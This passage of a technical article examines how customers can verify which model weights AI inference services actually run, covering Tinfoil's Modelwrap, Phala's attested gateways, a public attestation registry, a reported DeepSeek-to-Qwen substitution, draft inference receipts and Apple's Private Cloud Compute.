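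Some kernel settings weaken the check. One logs a corrupted block but still allows the read. Another checks each block only the first time the machine reads it, which the Linux kernel documentation says will miss tampering while the machine is running. A caller therefore needs to know how the machine configures dm-verity as well as which root it uses. Tinfoil publishes the source of its machine image, so a reader can look for these settings. The tool ignores the header that normally accompanies a dm-verity disk, because the header is on the disk and the host could alter it. Instead, it derives the hashing parameters from values that the attestation covers.

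### Placing the root under the hardware's signature

The tree protects the weights only if the root is genuine, since a host that could choose the root could also choose the weights. In Tinfoil's original description, the machine receives the root through the kernel command line, a list of settings that the kernel reads when it starts. The launch measurement covers that list.

The current design has one more link. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the root is now in a configuration file, and the kernel command line contains the file's SHA-256 hash. The machine starts as follows:

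1. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the kernel command line.
2. The boot software hashes the configuration file on disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line.
3. For machines with GPUs, it checks Nvidia's attestation of each one and stops if any fails.
4. It mounts the disk that holds the weights, read-only, with dm-verity set to the root from the configuration file.
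5. It starts the containers named in the file, including the one that runs the model.

The measurement fixes the command line, which fixes the configuration file, which fixes the root, which fixes every block of the weights. The report therefore determines which weights can load, even though the hardware signs it before the server reads any of them.

The caller still needs a reference value. Whenever Tinfoil releases a new configuration, an automated job on GitHub computes the machine's expected measurement, signs it, and adds it to a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Tinfoil's client software compares the quote with this entry before it sends any prompt. Customers of Tinfoil's general API connect to a gateway that also runs in a TEE and checks the model machines for them.

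A match shows that the machine runs the published configuration, but not necessarily the advertised weights. The configuration file lists a repository and commit beside the root, but the machine checks the data it reads from disk only against the root. Someone could list Google's official repository next to the root of a 4-bit copy, and the machine would start without an error. The model name that the endpoint reports is also just text in the same file.

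Catching a false label requires rebuilding the package from the named commit and comparing roots. Tinfoil provides the command, and the tool is open source. The rebuild involves downloading the entire model, which an evaluator can do easily but a phone app can't. The root for a given commit and schema never changes, so one person's rebuild is enough for everyone who trusts that person.

### What the checking costs

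The available figures for Modelwrap are the vendor's own. Tinfoil timed the one-off job of building a package for three models:

| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The two larger models work out at roughly 0.7 gigabytes a second, so the time grows about in proportion to size.

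The larger overhead comes when a server loads the model. Tinfoil found that reading all the files from fast solid-state drives took about 80% longer with checking in the worst case, when none of the files were already in the machine's memory. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so checking does not slow replies. The delay matters most to providers that start extra machines whenever demand rises.

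Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. The figure comes from Biggers (2025), whose patch, *dm-verity: use 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing when supported*, makes the kernel hash two blocks at once on processors that support it. Biggers cautioned that the speedup was hard to measure because the results varied a lot. If reads did become 35% faster on Tinfoil's servers, the delay would shrink from 80% to about 33%.

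The time hashing adds depends strongly on the speed of the storage. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed the delivery of a 140-gigabyte model to a server. A plain download took 2,220 seconds, and hashing the data as it arrived changed this by less than 0.1%. Reading the file again afterwards to hash it added 53%. These tests used a single hash instead of a tree, on a disk limited to 125 mebibytes a second. One processor core can hash much faster than that, so hashing during the download fit into the time spent waiting for the disk. On Tinfoil's faster drives, hashing takes up a noticeable part of the total time.

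### Weights inside the machine image

Tinfoil packages the weights separately from the operating system image because most of that image, such as the drivers and the boot software, is the same whatever the model. One machine image can then serve many models, and reviewers don't have to examine it again when the model changes. Tinfoil also considered putting the weights in the image, so that the image's measurement would cover everything, and agrees that this would give the same result.

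Kliukovkin measured a similar approach that stores model weights in container images on Kubernetes. At 140 gigabytes, the first start took 4,586 seconds, about twice as long as the 2,319 seconds for an ordinary download, because the software wrote the image to disk and then unpacked it. Later starts on the same server took under 12 seconds because the image was already there, while the ordinary method took nearly 41 minutes to download the model again. Kliukovkin used a tiny model padded with random data, so these times don't include loading a large model into GPUs. Much of the time saved comes from keeping the files on the server, which a provider can also do with a Modelwrap package.

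### Signed model files

Developers can also sign their models. The Open Source Security Foundation published a standard format for this in 2025. The developer hashes each file in the model's directory and signs the list of hashes. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Many signers use Sigstore, a free signing system. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore identifies signers through an existing login, signs a short digest of the file, and records the signature in a transparency log.

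The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats a signature as a claim by an identity, and the recipient has to decide whether to trust that identity before checking the signature.

Only someone who holds the model's files can check them against its signature, and at an AI endpoint that is the provider. A customer sees neither the files nor the check, so must trust the provider's claim that the check happened, unless measured software in a TEE performed it.

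A signature check that runs only once also can't detect later changes to the files. Tinfoil checks every read because it assumes that whoever runs the host might alter the disk after the signature check has passed. Kliukovkin proposes a signature check for Kubernetes that runs once, after the download. The checked files then stay in storage shared by several containers, where an administrator or a malicious container could still change them. The proposal reduces this risk by giving the model server read-only access, but otherwise depends on the machine and everyone who manages it being trustworthy, which a customer who suspects the provider can't assume.

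A signature can also be valid for the wrong model. Someone who controls the storage could substitute an older release, or a different model, that the same developer signed. Kliukovkin recommends specifying the expected model name and, where possible, the version along with the signer. A Modelwrap root doesn't have this problem because it matches only one set of files.

But signatures provide evidence about the author, which Modelwrap does not. A Modelwrap root leads back to a commit on Hugging Face, which anyone who had taken over the developer's account could have made. The checksums that Modelwrap compares come from the same site. If the developer has signed the files, a person rebuilding the package could verify the signature first and then compare the root. Together these checks would connect the running machine to the developer. They still wouldn't show that the model is safe, since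 integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, as Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*.

### Hashing once at startup

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He instead have the machine hash the whole model at start-up and sign the result. The hash covers the copy already in protected memory, so a later change to the disk has no effect on it. For data too large to keep in memory, their system checks each part against a published digest when the software reads it, much as dm-verity does.

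On an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU, hashing took 58 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 65 seconds for one with 9 billion. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, hashing a model with 70 billion would take eight or nine minutes. A provider does this once per start and can reuse the result for every request.

Their system then ties the model to each answer by having the machine sign a hash of the model's attestation, the system prompt, the input and the output after every reply. In their question-answering test, requesting a fresh hardware signature each time added about 0.1% to the running time, while signing with a key that the hardware had attested once added a few thousandths of a percent. Modelwrap does not sign each reply this way. A Tinfoil customer instead relies on the encrypted connection, which ends inside a machine that can load only the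 committed weights.

If the weights were wrong, Duddu and He's machine would still load them, and anyone who checked the signed hash would see the change. A machine with Modelwrap would fail to load the model. Callers therefore have to check both the weights hash and the launch measurement in Duddu and He's design, but only the launch measurement with Modelwrap. Both designs depend on measured software working correctly, a hashing script in the first and the Linux kernel in the second.

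### Quantized files and quantized serving

A common worry about open-weight endpoints is that the provider is serving a quantized model. Modelwrap makes this detectable when the provider has swapped the weight files for quantized ones. A 4-bit file contains different bytes from the 16-bit original, so it has a different root hash. The provider would have to publish a new configuration, and anyone who rebuilt the package from the named commit would see that the hashes differ.

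The root doesn't cover what happens to the weights after they are read from disk. A serving program can read 16-bit weights and convert them to 8 or 4 bits as it loads them. It can also keep the KV cache, its working memory for a conversation, at lower precision. In both cases every disk read succeeds and the root stays the same. The precision depends on the serving program and its settings, so attesting only a hash of the weights would not prove what precision the provider uses.

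Tinfoil's wider measurement does cover these things. The sample configuration in Tinfoil's guide identifies the serving container by digest and gives the command that starts vLLM. Both are in the file whose hash is on the kernel command line. A caller can read the command and see whether it specifies lower precision, but must also know vLLM's defaults and what the container does with them.

Some changes would not appear in any setting. For example, Tinfoil mentions that providers might shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account) when traffic is heavy. A program written to do this would have the same measurement at busy and quiet times, so the caller would have to read its source code to find the rule.

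A provider may also openly serve a quantized model. The root then identifies the quantized file, and the caller may want to know whether it was made faithfully from the developer's weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigates this for GGUF, a file format people use mainly to run models on their own computers. The developer may sign the full-precision weights, but a third party usually makes the quantized version.

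One study examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable model files. None of the 198 had enough recorded information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. By a generous count, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of them. But no repository recorded the compiler and settings used to build the conversion program, and the file format has no field for them.

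The compiler matters because it decides how the processor rounds. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations at once and round only at the end. When the conversion program searches for the best scale for a small group of weights, two candidates may be almost equally good, and the difference in rounding can change which one it picks and therefore which 4-bit codes it stores. Liu and Tsai found that turning off the combined operation gave identical files on the two types of computer they compared. The model's prediction error, measured as perplexity, rose by 0.06%, which was within the noise.

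They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of detail. Using only the model's description page, they reproduced one. With the compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on x86 processors and five on ARM processors. The remaining file came from an older version of the conversion program, and they never found the publisher's environment. When they recomputed the calibration data from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. A publisher therefore has to release the original calibration file.

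Liu and Tsai argue that signing the quantized file would not solve this, because a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file. A Modelwrap root has the same limit, since it proves only that the endpoint serves the quantized file. To connect that file to the original weights, somebody has to repeat the conversion or trust whoever did it. Liu and Tsai also mention, but did not test, running the conversion in a TEE that signs a statement of the program and its inputs. Callers can avoid the problem if the developer publishes a quantized version itself. The problem recurs with every further change because, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes, each transformation requires a new hash and a new signature.

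The count of 0 in 198 applies to GGUF files, and many commercial endpoints use other formats. Liu and Tsai also required a complete record, but an outsider could reproduce at least three of the 198 files, and probably more, by guessing the missing settings.

### A root for private weights

A company that keeps its weights secret can still use Modelwrap by running it on its own copy. The root goes into the configuration and the measurement as usual. The company can also encrypt the disk and release the key only to a machine that has passed attestation, which keeps the weights secret from Tinfoil as well.

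Customers can then confirm that the weights haven't changed since last month by checking that the root is the same. Two customers can compare roots to learn whether they are getting the same model. An evaluator who recorded the root during testing could later tell whether the published results still apply.

Customers can't rebuild the package, so they can't tell which model the root hash stands for. A company could pack a small model under the name of its best one, and the root hash would be stable from the first day. If the root hash changes, customers can't tell whether the company fixed a bug or substituted a cheaper model. Someone with access to the weights has to vouch for which model the root hash identifies. Tinfoil (2026) describes one arrangement, developed with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, in which an auditor's test runs on a developer's weights inside a TEE and the auditor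 takes away only the results.

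## Attested gateways and the problem of routing

Modelwrap ties weights to one machine, but many services put a gateway in front of their model servers, so a customer's request reaches a different machine first. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026), an audit of the AI service Venice, lists the gateway's jobs as checking the customer's key, counting tokens for billing and choosing where to send the request. A gateway can run in a TEE and return a genuine quote while the model runs on a machine with no attestation.

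### Claude models with an Intel TDX label

Phala runs open-weight models in TEEs and also resells access to other companies' models. Its catalogue page *Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) lists Phala as the provider and Intel TDX as the hardware. Under "Verification" it lists a receipt, a "gateway report" and an "attested upstream". An upstream is the machine or company that a gateway forwards a request to. Phala's page for a closed OpenAI model, *OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), has the same TDX label. A customer could easily conclude that Phala holds these weights in an Intel-protected machine.

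Other catalogue pages suggest a narrower meaning. Phala's *Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) names the provider as "anthropic" and describes the offer as a "TDX route". For an open-weight model, Phala's *DeepSeek V3.1* (2025) uses the label "GPU TEE" instead. Models of this size run on GPUs, so the "TDX" label, which refers to a CPU feature, may describe only the gateway server in front of the model.

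According to Phala's *Attestation report*, the signed report comes from the gateway's own TDX machine. Its quote commits to the caller's nonce, the hash of a file listing the containers that the gateway runs, and the gateway's public keys for encrypted connections, encrypted prompts and signed receipts. Older versions of the interface returned the model machine's attestation in this report, but Phala now keeps the results of upstream checks in separate records. A caller who verifies the report therefore learns about the gateway's software and keys, but nothing about the weights.

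There was no second report for Claude. In July 2026, Phala's *Attested Routing* explained that requests did not require attestation by default, so the gateway could pass them to an unattested provider. A caller could add a setting that required an attested upstream provider. The gateway would then fail closed, refusing to forward the prompt if no provider passed the check. Phala's example of a model that "always fails this check" was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the setting, the gateway returned the answer with a signed receipt. Phala's *Provider Verification* specifies that this receipt recorded a failed upstream check, marked as not required.

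Phala later tightened the policy, and by November 2026 every model at its main address required a verified upstream, according to its *Trust Boundary*. An FAQ answer in Phala's *Confidential AI Models* describes the catalogue as drawn from open-weight families and does not mention Claude. If the gateway enforces the new policy, it should refuse a request for Claude unless someone attests the servers that run it. Only the operator of those servers could supply that evidence, as Anthropic's proof system of November 2026 is meant to do within Anthropic's own network.

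### Which link each signature covers

Phala's *Private Inference* describes two encrypted connections in the chain for an open-weight model that Phala hosts itself. The first ends inside the gateway, and the second ends inside the machine that runs the model. Each machine's connection key appears in its own attestation quote. The table shows a request's path along this chain.

| Part of the chain | What the evidence covers | Who checks it |
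|---|---|---|
| Caller to gateway | The gateway's quote contains the key for the connection | The caller, if its software does so |
| Inside the gateway | The measurement identifies the software that handles the decrypted prompt | The caller, against a list of reviewed releases |
| Gateway to upstream | The upstream's evidence contains a key, and the gateway forwards prompts only over a connection tied to it | The gateway; the caller can check the stored evidence again |
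| Inside the upstream | Anything from one model server to a router in front of many | The gateway, as far as the evidence reaches |
| Weights | Usually nothing | Nobody |

When Phala routed a Claude request in July, the evidence stopped after the second row.

The third row depends on the second. The caller never talks to the upstream machine, so it relies on the gateway's program to verify that machine and to stop if verification fails. The gateway's quote identifies the program, but the caller has to get the list of acceptable hashes from somewhere other than the gateway. The report includes a code repository address and a commit, but the gateway fills in those fields itself, and Phala warns against relying on them.

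For the third and fourth rows, the gateway stores a record that Phala calls an attested session. It contains the upstream's evidence, the key that the gateway enforced and a set of claims. Each claim has a status (asserted, refuted or unknown) and a source, which shows whether it rests on hardware proof or on the provider's or operator's own statement. Each session's name is the hash of its contents, so editing a session changes its name.

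In November, Phala still described one of the standard claims, about where the weights came from, as "not generally proven". Another standard claim concerns the GPU, but a genuine Nvidia attestation does not by itself show that the GPU is attached to the protected processor serving the request, so a dishonest operator might present evidence from a card in another server.

The upstream service can itself be a gateway. Phala forwards requests to Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Chutes and several other companies, some of which put one attested router in front of many models. The session then attests only the router, and the identity of the model behind it depends on what the router reports. Venice also relies on other companies. NEAR AI (2026) announced in March that it would run verifiably private models for Venice's users, and Bednar traced a Venice route on which Phala operates the gateway.

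On that route, the user's computer encrypts the prompt to a key in a TDX quote. The gateway decrypts it and forwards it to an attested router, which passes it on to a GPU machine. Bednar, who wrote a program that connects to Venice this way, verified the chain as far as the router. The gateway checked the router's attestation, but on Venice's route it only recorded the result and would not have blocked the request if the check had failed. The gateway also ran a development version of its operating system and built its program at start-up from cached files, so the attestation did not establish which code ran. Nor would it reveal whether an operator had installed an administrator login key. The measured claims did not cover the model-serving software or the weights.

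These faults compound. If callers can't tell exactly which program the gateway is running, they also can't tell whether it checked the next machine.

### A public registry of attested endpoints

The security researcher Andrew Miller runs a registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, that tests such services automatically. A program sends requests to each provider every day, checks the evidence that comes back and publishes the results. By August 2026 it covered about twenty providers, according to Bednar. A snapshot from mid-May 2026 covers four services and 22 endpoints, with one row for each and a column for each layer of evidence:

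| Layer | What a pass means |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The evidence includes the random number that the probe has just sent |
| TDX quote | The quote passes verification |
| Key binding | The quote contains the key that the caller will use |
| GPU evidence | The GPU's attestation passes |
| Signing address | The address that signs replies derives from the attested key |
| Software hash | The evidence commits to the file that lists the machine's containers |
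| Backend | The machine behind the gateway has passed attestation too |

None of the 22 endpoints passed the backend check; seven failed, and the table has no result for the other fifteen. Most endpoints that returned any evidence passed the nonce, quote and key checks, so the gap was in the handover from gateway to model server.

A final column turns green when an endpoint passes every layer that its type of service requires. One endpoint passed, a GLM-5 model from Venice, even though its backend cell showed a failure. The scoring evidently did not require the backend layer for Venice, but it counted the same pattern of results as a gap for NEAR AI's own endpoints. The registry includes a warning that a green row does not mean the whole path is private.

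A blank cell might result from the probe, a temporary outage or an old model list, as well as from a provider withholding evidence. Tinfoil's rows were entirely blank, yet the registry's manual review gave it one of the best verdicts. The probe had failed to connect to two of Tinfoil's models, in one case because the server's name did not resolve. The registry labels Tinfoil's other machines as using AMD's SEV-SNP, which produces no TDX quote, so a blank in the TDX column is unsurprising. Two of Venice's models timed out after 60 seconds, and two of NEAR AI's rows were blank because the probe had asked for model names that the service didn't recognise.

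Miller's registry might also accept a forged verdict. Intel and Nvidia can return their verdicts on a machine as signed messages, but the registry reads these messages with checking code from Phala that doesn't verify the signatures. The registry lists this among its known limitations.

A program can't judge everything, so the registry's reviewers also assign a grade by hand. They check whether the operator has a way into the system, whether outsiders can see software updates, and whether the published code matches the code that runs. Stage 1 is the better of the two grades in the table.

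| Service | Verdict in May 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, with a strict client | Stage 1 | Software changes appear on a public blockchain, and the client rejects new software until someone reviews it |
| RedPill, on Phala's machines | Stage 0 | The machines ran a development system with remote login for the operator |
| RedPill, through Chutes | Stage 0 | Chutes exposed neither GPU evidence nor a software hash |
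| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | Reviewers found that the settings the operator controls do not touch the prompt's path |
| Venice, infrastructure | Stage 0 to 1 | The result depends on which company runs the model |
| Venice, instructions for AI agents | Stage 0 | The instructions taught none of the standard checks |

RedPill is Phala's service for reaching many models through one address. Its model names give little idea of who runs each model. In the matrix, a GPT-OSS model whose name begins with "phala" went through NEAR AI, and a DeepSeek model with the same prefix went through Chutes.

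NEAR AI's verdict holds only for customers whose client does the extra checks. No client could fix the remote-login problem at RedPill. The measurement included the software that installs the operator's login key, so a caller who verified everything would have confirmed that the operator could get in. Phala could have removed the problem by switching to the production version of the same system, but it had not done so at the time of the snapshot.

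### The substitution of 5 May 2026

The strict client in the NEAR AI verdict is a version of Hermes Agent, a program for running AI agents, with a proposed set of extra checks. One of them compares the model name in the attested evidence with the name the user requested. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that this check caught a live substitution on 5 May 2026, when the client asked for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the evidence named Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

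DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token, according to Phala's catalogue. Judging by its name, the Qwen substitute has 122 billion weights and uses 10 billion for each token. It therefore has less than a fifth as many weights and would normally cost much less to run.

The registry's notes on NEAR AI's gateway report the event and help explain how it could happen. Until the spring, the gateway looked up its model servers at an address that the operator could rewrite. In March and April, NEAR AI removed that address and made the gateway verify each server's Intel and Nvidia evidence before using that server. But it left the list of permitted software hashes unset, so the gateway would accept any TDX machine with up-to-date firmware. A server running Qwen could pass with a fresh nonce, a valid quote and a genuine GPU, because none of these checks identifies which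 model the server has loaded.

The registry's one-clause account gives no cause, duration, number of affected customers or response from NEAR AI. One innocent explanation is that someone made a retired model's name an alias for a newer model. The gateway evidently supports aliases, because when the probe requested an older DeepSeek model, NEAR AI returned an error that the name was "not a valid model name or alias". Even if an alias was the cause, an evaluator would have attributed Qwen's behaviour to DeepSeek.

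The comparison worked because the evidence contained the Qwen model's real name. An operator could try to hide a substitution by changing that name, so for each model the client keeps a list of the hashes it will accept for the software, the operating system image and the public key of the service that issues the machine's keys. It also checks the exact version of the file that sets up the model's containers. To hide a swap, the operator would have to load other weights without changing anything the client checks. Writing the weights' root hash into the same configuration, as Modelwrap does, would prevent this.

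### Receipts for single replies

A quote describes a machine, but a customer may want evidence about a single reply. Receipts provide this by tying a request and its response to a signing key the hardware has attested. Phala's *Receipt* documents the receipts its gateway issues. Each contains the model name the client requested, a hash of the request as it arrived and a hash of the response as it left. A log of the events in between records the chosen route, the model name used for the upstream and the result of the upstream check.

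A caller who holds the original messages can recompute both hashes and compare the requested name with the upstream's, the kind of comparison that exposed the Qwen model. However, the gateway is the only signer. According to Phala's *Receipts and Sessions*, the receipt records the gateway's assertion about the upstream, and an independent audit must also verify the evidence in the session.

There is no standard receipt format yet. Tsyrulnikov (2026) has proposed one to the IETF, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, whose July draft expires in January 2027. The program inside the TEE signs an AIR receipt after handling one request. Each receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, which Tsyrulnikov classifies by how far others can confirm them.

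| Field | How a recipient can confirm it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | It can't; the program chooses the text |
| Issuer, time, receipt number, policy version, running time and memory use | It can't, beyond basic plausibility checks |
| Hash of the model files | By comparing it with a known-good hash |
| Hashes of the request and response | By recomputing them from its own copies |
| Nonce (optional) | By comparing it with the number it supplied |
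| Hash of the attestation document, and the measurements | By obtaining the document, verifying it and comparing the values |

As with encrypted connections, the hardware's quote must cover the signing key, or the signature is not evidence that a program in a TEE produced the receipt. Tsyrulnikov also requires the program to use the signing key only for receipts, so that nobody can pass off another signed message as one. A recipient that checks only the signature and the format is not allowed to describe the receipt as evidence from a TEE.

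The draft is explicit about what a valid receipt leaves unproven:

- The hash of the model files does not prove that the machine loaded those files. That conclusion requires a check of the software that does the loading.
- Even if the files match, the server may have quantized the model while loading it.
- The hashes of the request and response do not prove that the model produced that response to that request. The signing program could have obtained the text elsewhere.
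- A receipt covers only the processor's TEE and says nothing about whether the GPU was in confidential mode.
- The attestation usually dates from when the machine started, so a receipt does not prove that the work happened at a particular time.
- A set of receipts may be incomplete, since a provider can withhold some of them.

Routing poses a further difficulty because AIR covers one request, one model and one attested program, while a gateway and a model server are two programs. If the gateway signs the receipt, the model hash is the gateway's claim about another machine. If the model server signs, the request hash may not match the caller's copy, because the gateway can change the request before forwarding it. Phala's gateway, for instance, removes its own routing settings. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could link receipts by including the previous receipt's hash in each new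 one, but the draft doesn't define how.

An early version of the draft had a field that might have marked the difference. In March 2026, Tsyrulnikov gave "GatewayOnly" and "FullAttestation" as examples of security modes that a program could report. By July the field allowed only "production" and "evaluation", and the draft warned recipients never to treat either as evidence of security. A program's report of its own security level proves nothing, because a dishonest gateway could have claimed full attestation.

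Phala's receipts record the route but contain no hash of the weights, while AIR receipts have a field for that hash but don't record the route.

### What a client has to check

For attestation to rule out a substitution like the one in May, a client has to follow the evidence past the gateway to the machine that holds the weights. With the services described here, that involves the following steps:

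1. Verify the gateway's quote with a fresh nonce, compare its software hash with an independently obtained list, and accept only a connection that uses the attested key.
2. Require an attested upstream, so that the gateway refuses the request if the check fails. A label in the model list isn't enough. Phala notes that its list of TEE models reflects a property of the model, while the requirement applies to the provider that actually serves the request.
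3. Fetch the upstream's evidence and verify it directly, including the signatures on any verdicts from Intel and Nvidia. Treat a claim marked "unknown" as unproven, as Phala's *TCB and Claims* recommends.
4. Check that the evidence comes from the model server. If it comes from a router, the same checks have to continue behind it.
5. Compare the model server's software and configuration with the hashes expected for that particular model, including a root hash for its weights.
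6. Compare the attested model name with the requested one, and stop if they differ.
7. After the reply, verify the receipt and confirm that it names the upstream that passed these checks.

The client has to repeat the upstream checks whenever the route changes, since the next request may go to another machine. On Phala's service, a client can limit a request to sessions it has already checked, and the gateway refuses the request if none of them is available. But a session's identifier changes every time the gateway verifies the upstream again, so the client needs to look up the current identifier shortly before using it.

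Ordinary client software doesn't do these checks. Phala states that normal clients neither verify the quote nor audit receipts, and Tinfoil cautions in its setup guide for Hermes Agent that clients using the common OpenAI format don't automatically check attestation when they connect. Both companies offer software that checks attestation. Bednar's program for Venice runs on the user's computer, checks the gateway's attestation, encrypts the prompt and gives other applications an ordinary API.

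Strict checks also require ongoing maintenance. A legitimate update changes the software's hash, and the Hermes client then rejects the provider until someone has reviewed the new version. If the review is delayed, users lose access to a model that may be the one they asked for.

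## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the attestation of a whole fleet

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, that are too demanding for the on-device model. Apple builds the client's checks into its operating systems, so iPhone users get them without installing anything. The phone accepts any server in the fleet that can show it is running software listed in a public log.

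*Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post in which Apple introduced the design, sets five requirements. Servers must keep no personal data after they reply. Technical means, not just policy, must enforce the guarantees. Staff must have no privileged access, attackers must be unable to target particular users, and outside researchers must be able to verify the guarantees. These requirements protect the prompt but don't require Apple to show which model wrote the reply.

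### How an iPhone chooses its servers

A request goes through these steps:

1. Software on the device works out whether the local model can handle the task. If not, it builds a request containing the prompt, the name of the model it wants and the settings for generating the reply.
2. A load balancer, which spreads work across servers, suggests a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
3. The device checks each server's attestation and its certificate, which Apple issued when it admitted the machine to the fleet.
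4. It compares the attested measurements with the releases in the public log and drops any server that doesn't match.
5. It encrypts the request with a key, then encrypts that key separately to the public key of each remaining server.
6. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
7. One of the chosen servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

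In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones and confirmed that it follows the PCC protocol. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting ran on the device, while summarising a text or an email ran in the cloud. The device did not tell the user which model it was using and had no setting to restrict it to the local one.

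Apple designed the original servers around its own chips. Each server starts from a chain of signed software and runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed for that machine. The Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip that holds the keys, loads this list, and nobody can add programs to it while the server is running. Apple also left out remote login and debugging tools, so its administrators lack the kind of access that the registry's reviewers found on RedPill's machines.

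Some newer features add a link that the phone doesn't check directly. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policy documents, recorded the table of contents of Apple's PCC security guide. It lists an agent that runs on "proxy nodes" and coordinates work across other servers. It also lists a chapter on "transitive trust", which means that servers validate other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device. As with an attested gateway, the user depends on the first server's checking program, which should appear in PCC's log like any other program.

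### The log and the published software

Logs of this kind are usually built as a hash tree like the one Modelwrap builds over a disk. The lowest level holds the log entries, which are hashed together in pairs, and the operator signs the top hash. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies 20 hashes that the phone uses to recompute the top one. Anyone who saved an earlier top hash can ask for proof that the current log extends the old one, so deleting or rewriting an entry causes a mismatch. An operator could still try to show phones one log and researchers another, and outsiders can catch this only by comparing the top hashes they have received.

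Apple committed to logging the measurements of all code that runs on PCC and to publishing every production software image. It publishes the images within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Phones can therefore send data to a release that no outsider has yet examined, which the strict Hermes client would refuse to do. Users may learn of a bad release only after it has handled their requests, but Apple can't later deny having used it because the log preserves the evidence.

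Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes a research environment that runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download the published programs, start a release and modify it. Apple also published source code for some components, including the one that builds and checks attestations and the one that enforces the log check on the device. It offers up to $1 million for reported flaws, with the top reward for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions.

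Most of the software is available only as compiled programs. Dittmar and colleagues note that the builds are not reproducible and that the programs lack symbols, such as function names, that would make them easier to read. A researcher can confirm that a published program matches the log but has to read machine code to work out what the program does.

Apple's published source code doesn't always predict what its servers do. In that code, a server checks the signature on a token showing that the device may use PCC. Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature with zeros, and the servers still answered as long as the request also carried a valid single-use token. They concluded that the check exists but appears to be switched off. Apple's phones compare measurements of code, so a reader of the log would also need to know the code's settings to tell what the servers do.

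### Why nobody can choose a user's server

Attestation cannot rule out every physical attack, so Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who controls one server from directing a particular person's requests to it. Apple calls this target diffusion. The relay hides the user's IP address. The single-use token proves that the sender may use the service, but a blind signature prevents Apple from linking the token to the account that received it. The load balancer receives only the information it needs to route the request to the right model.

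Encrypting each request to a small group of servers also limits the damage from a compromised server. Apple's post gives no fleet size, but if there were 10,000 servers, the load balancer picked evenly, and each phone encrypted its request to 10 of them, one compromised server could read at most one request in a thousand, and the attacker couldn't choose which.

This arrangement also makes it harder for Apple to serve the genuine model to evaluators and a cheaper one to everyone else, because its load balancer routes requests without identifying the user. Software on a server could still detect a benchmark question after decrypting it, but the code for this would have to appear in the published software.

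An attacker who also took over the load balancer could add the compromised server to every phone's group. Apple says outsiders can audit the selection statistically. In June 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the design in *PCC*, based only on Apple's announcement. The review called the design's conventional security excellent, but warned that an attacker with this much control should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditing happens at the network level. Apple did not address this objection in its posts of October 2024 or June 2026.

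Dittmar and colleagues found weaknesses in the tokens too:

- The single-use tokens worked between two and five times.
- Tokens from one Mac worked on another, even when they mixed one device's long-lived token with the other's single-use tokens. Apple's documentation described a check that should have prevented this.
- A value stored with each single-use token links it to the device's long-lived token. Anyone holding all three could tell which requests came from the same device.

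Only the server that processes a request receives all three values, which limits the risk from the last flaw. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

### Whether the weights are covered

Apple's posts show that the servers protect model files from tampering, but not whether an outsider could notice if Apple itself changed the model.

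Apple states that code and "model assets" have the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume, the sealed part of a Mac's disk that holds the operating system. That protection uses a hash tree whose top hash Apple signs. It should stop an intruder from altering the weights, but Apple can sign new ones at any time. An outsider would notice the change only if the attestation or the log included the weights.

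| Question | What Apple's posts establish |
|---|---|
| Do servers protect model files from tampering? | Yes |
| Does the attestation that phones check include a hash of the weights? | Not settled; the stated guarantee is that it includes all code |
| Does the public log record the models? | Not settled; the commitment is to log measurements of all code |
| Can outsiders download the weights? | Not promised; the published images contain the operating system, applications and "all relevant executables" |

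The security guide's contents list doesn't settle the matter either. It includes a chapter on "cloud-distributed assets" that help manage a server's behaviour while it is running, but doesn't identify them. They might include model weights or adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that adjust a general model to a task such as summarising.

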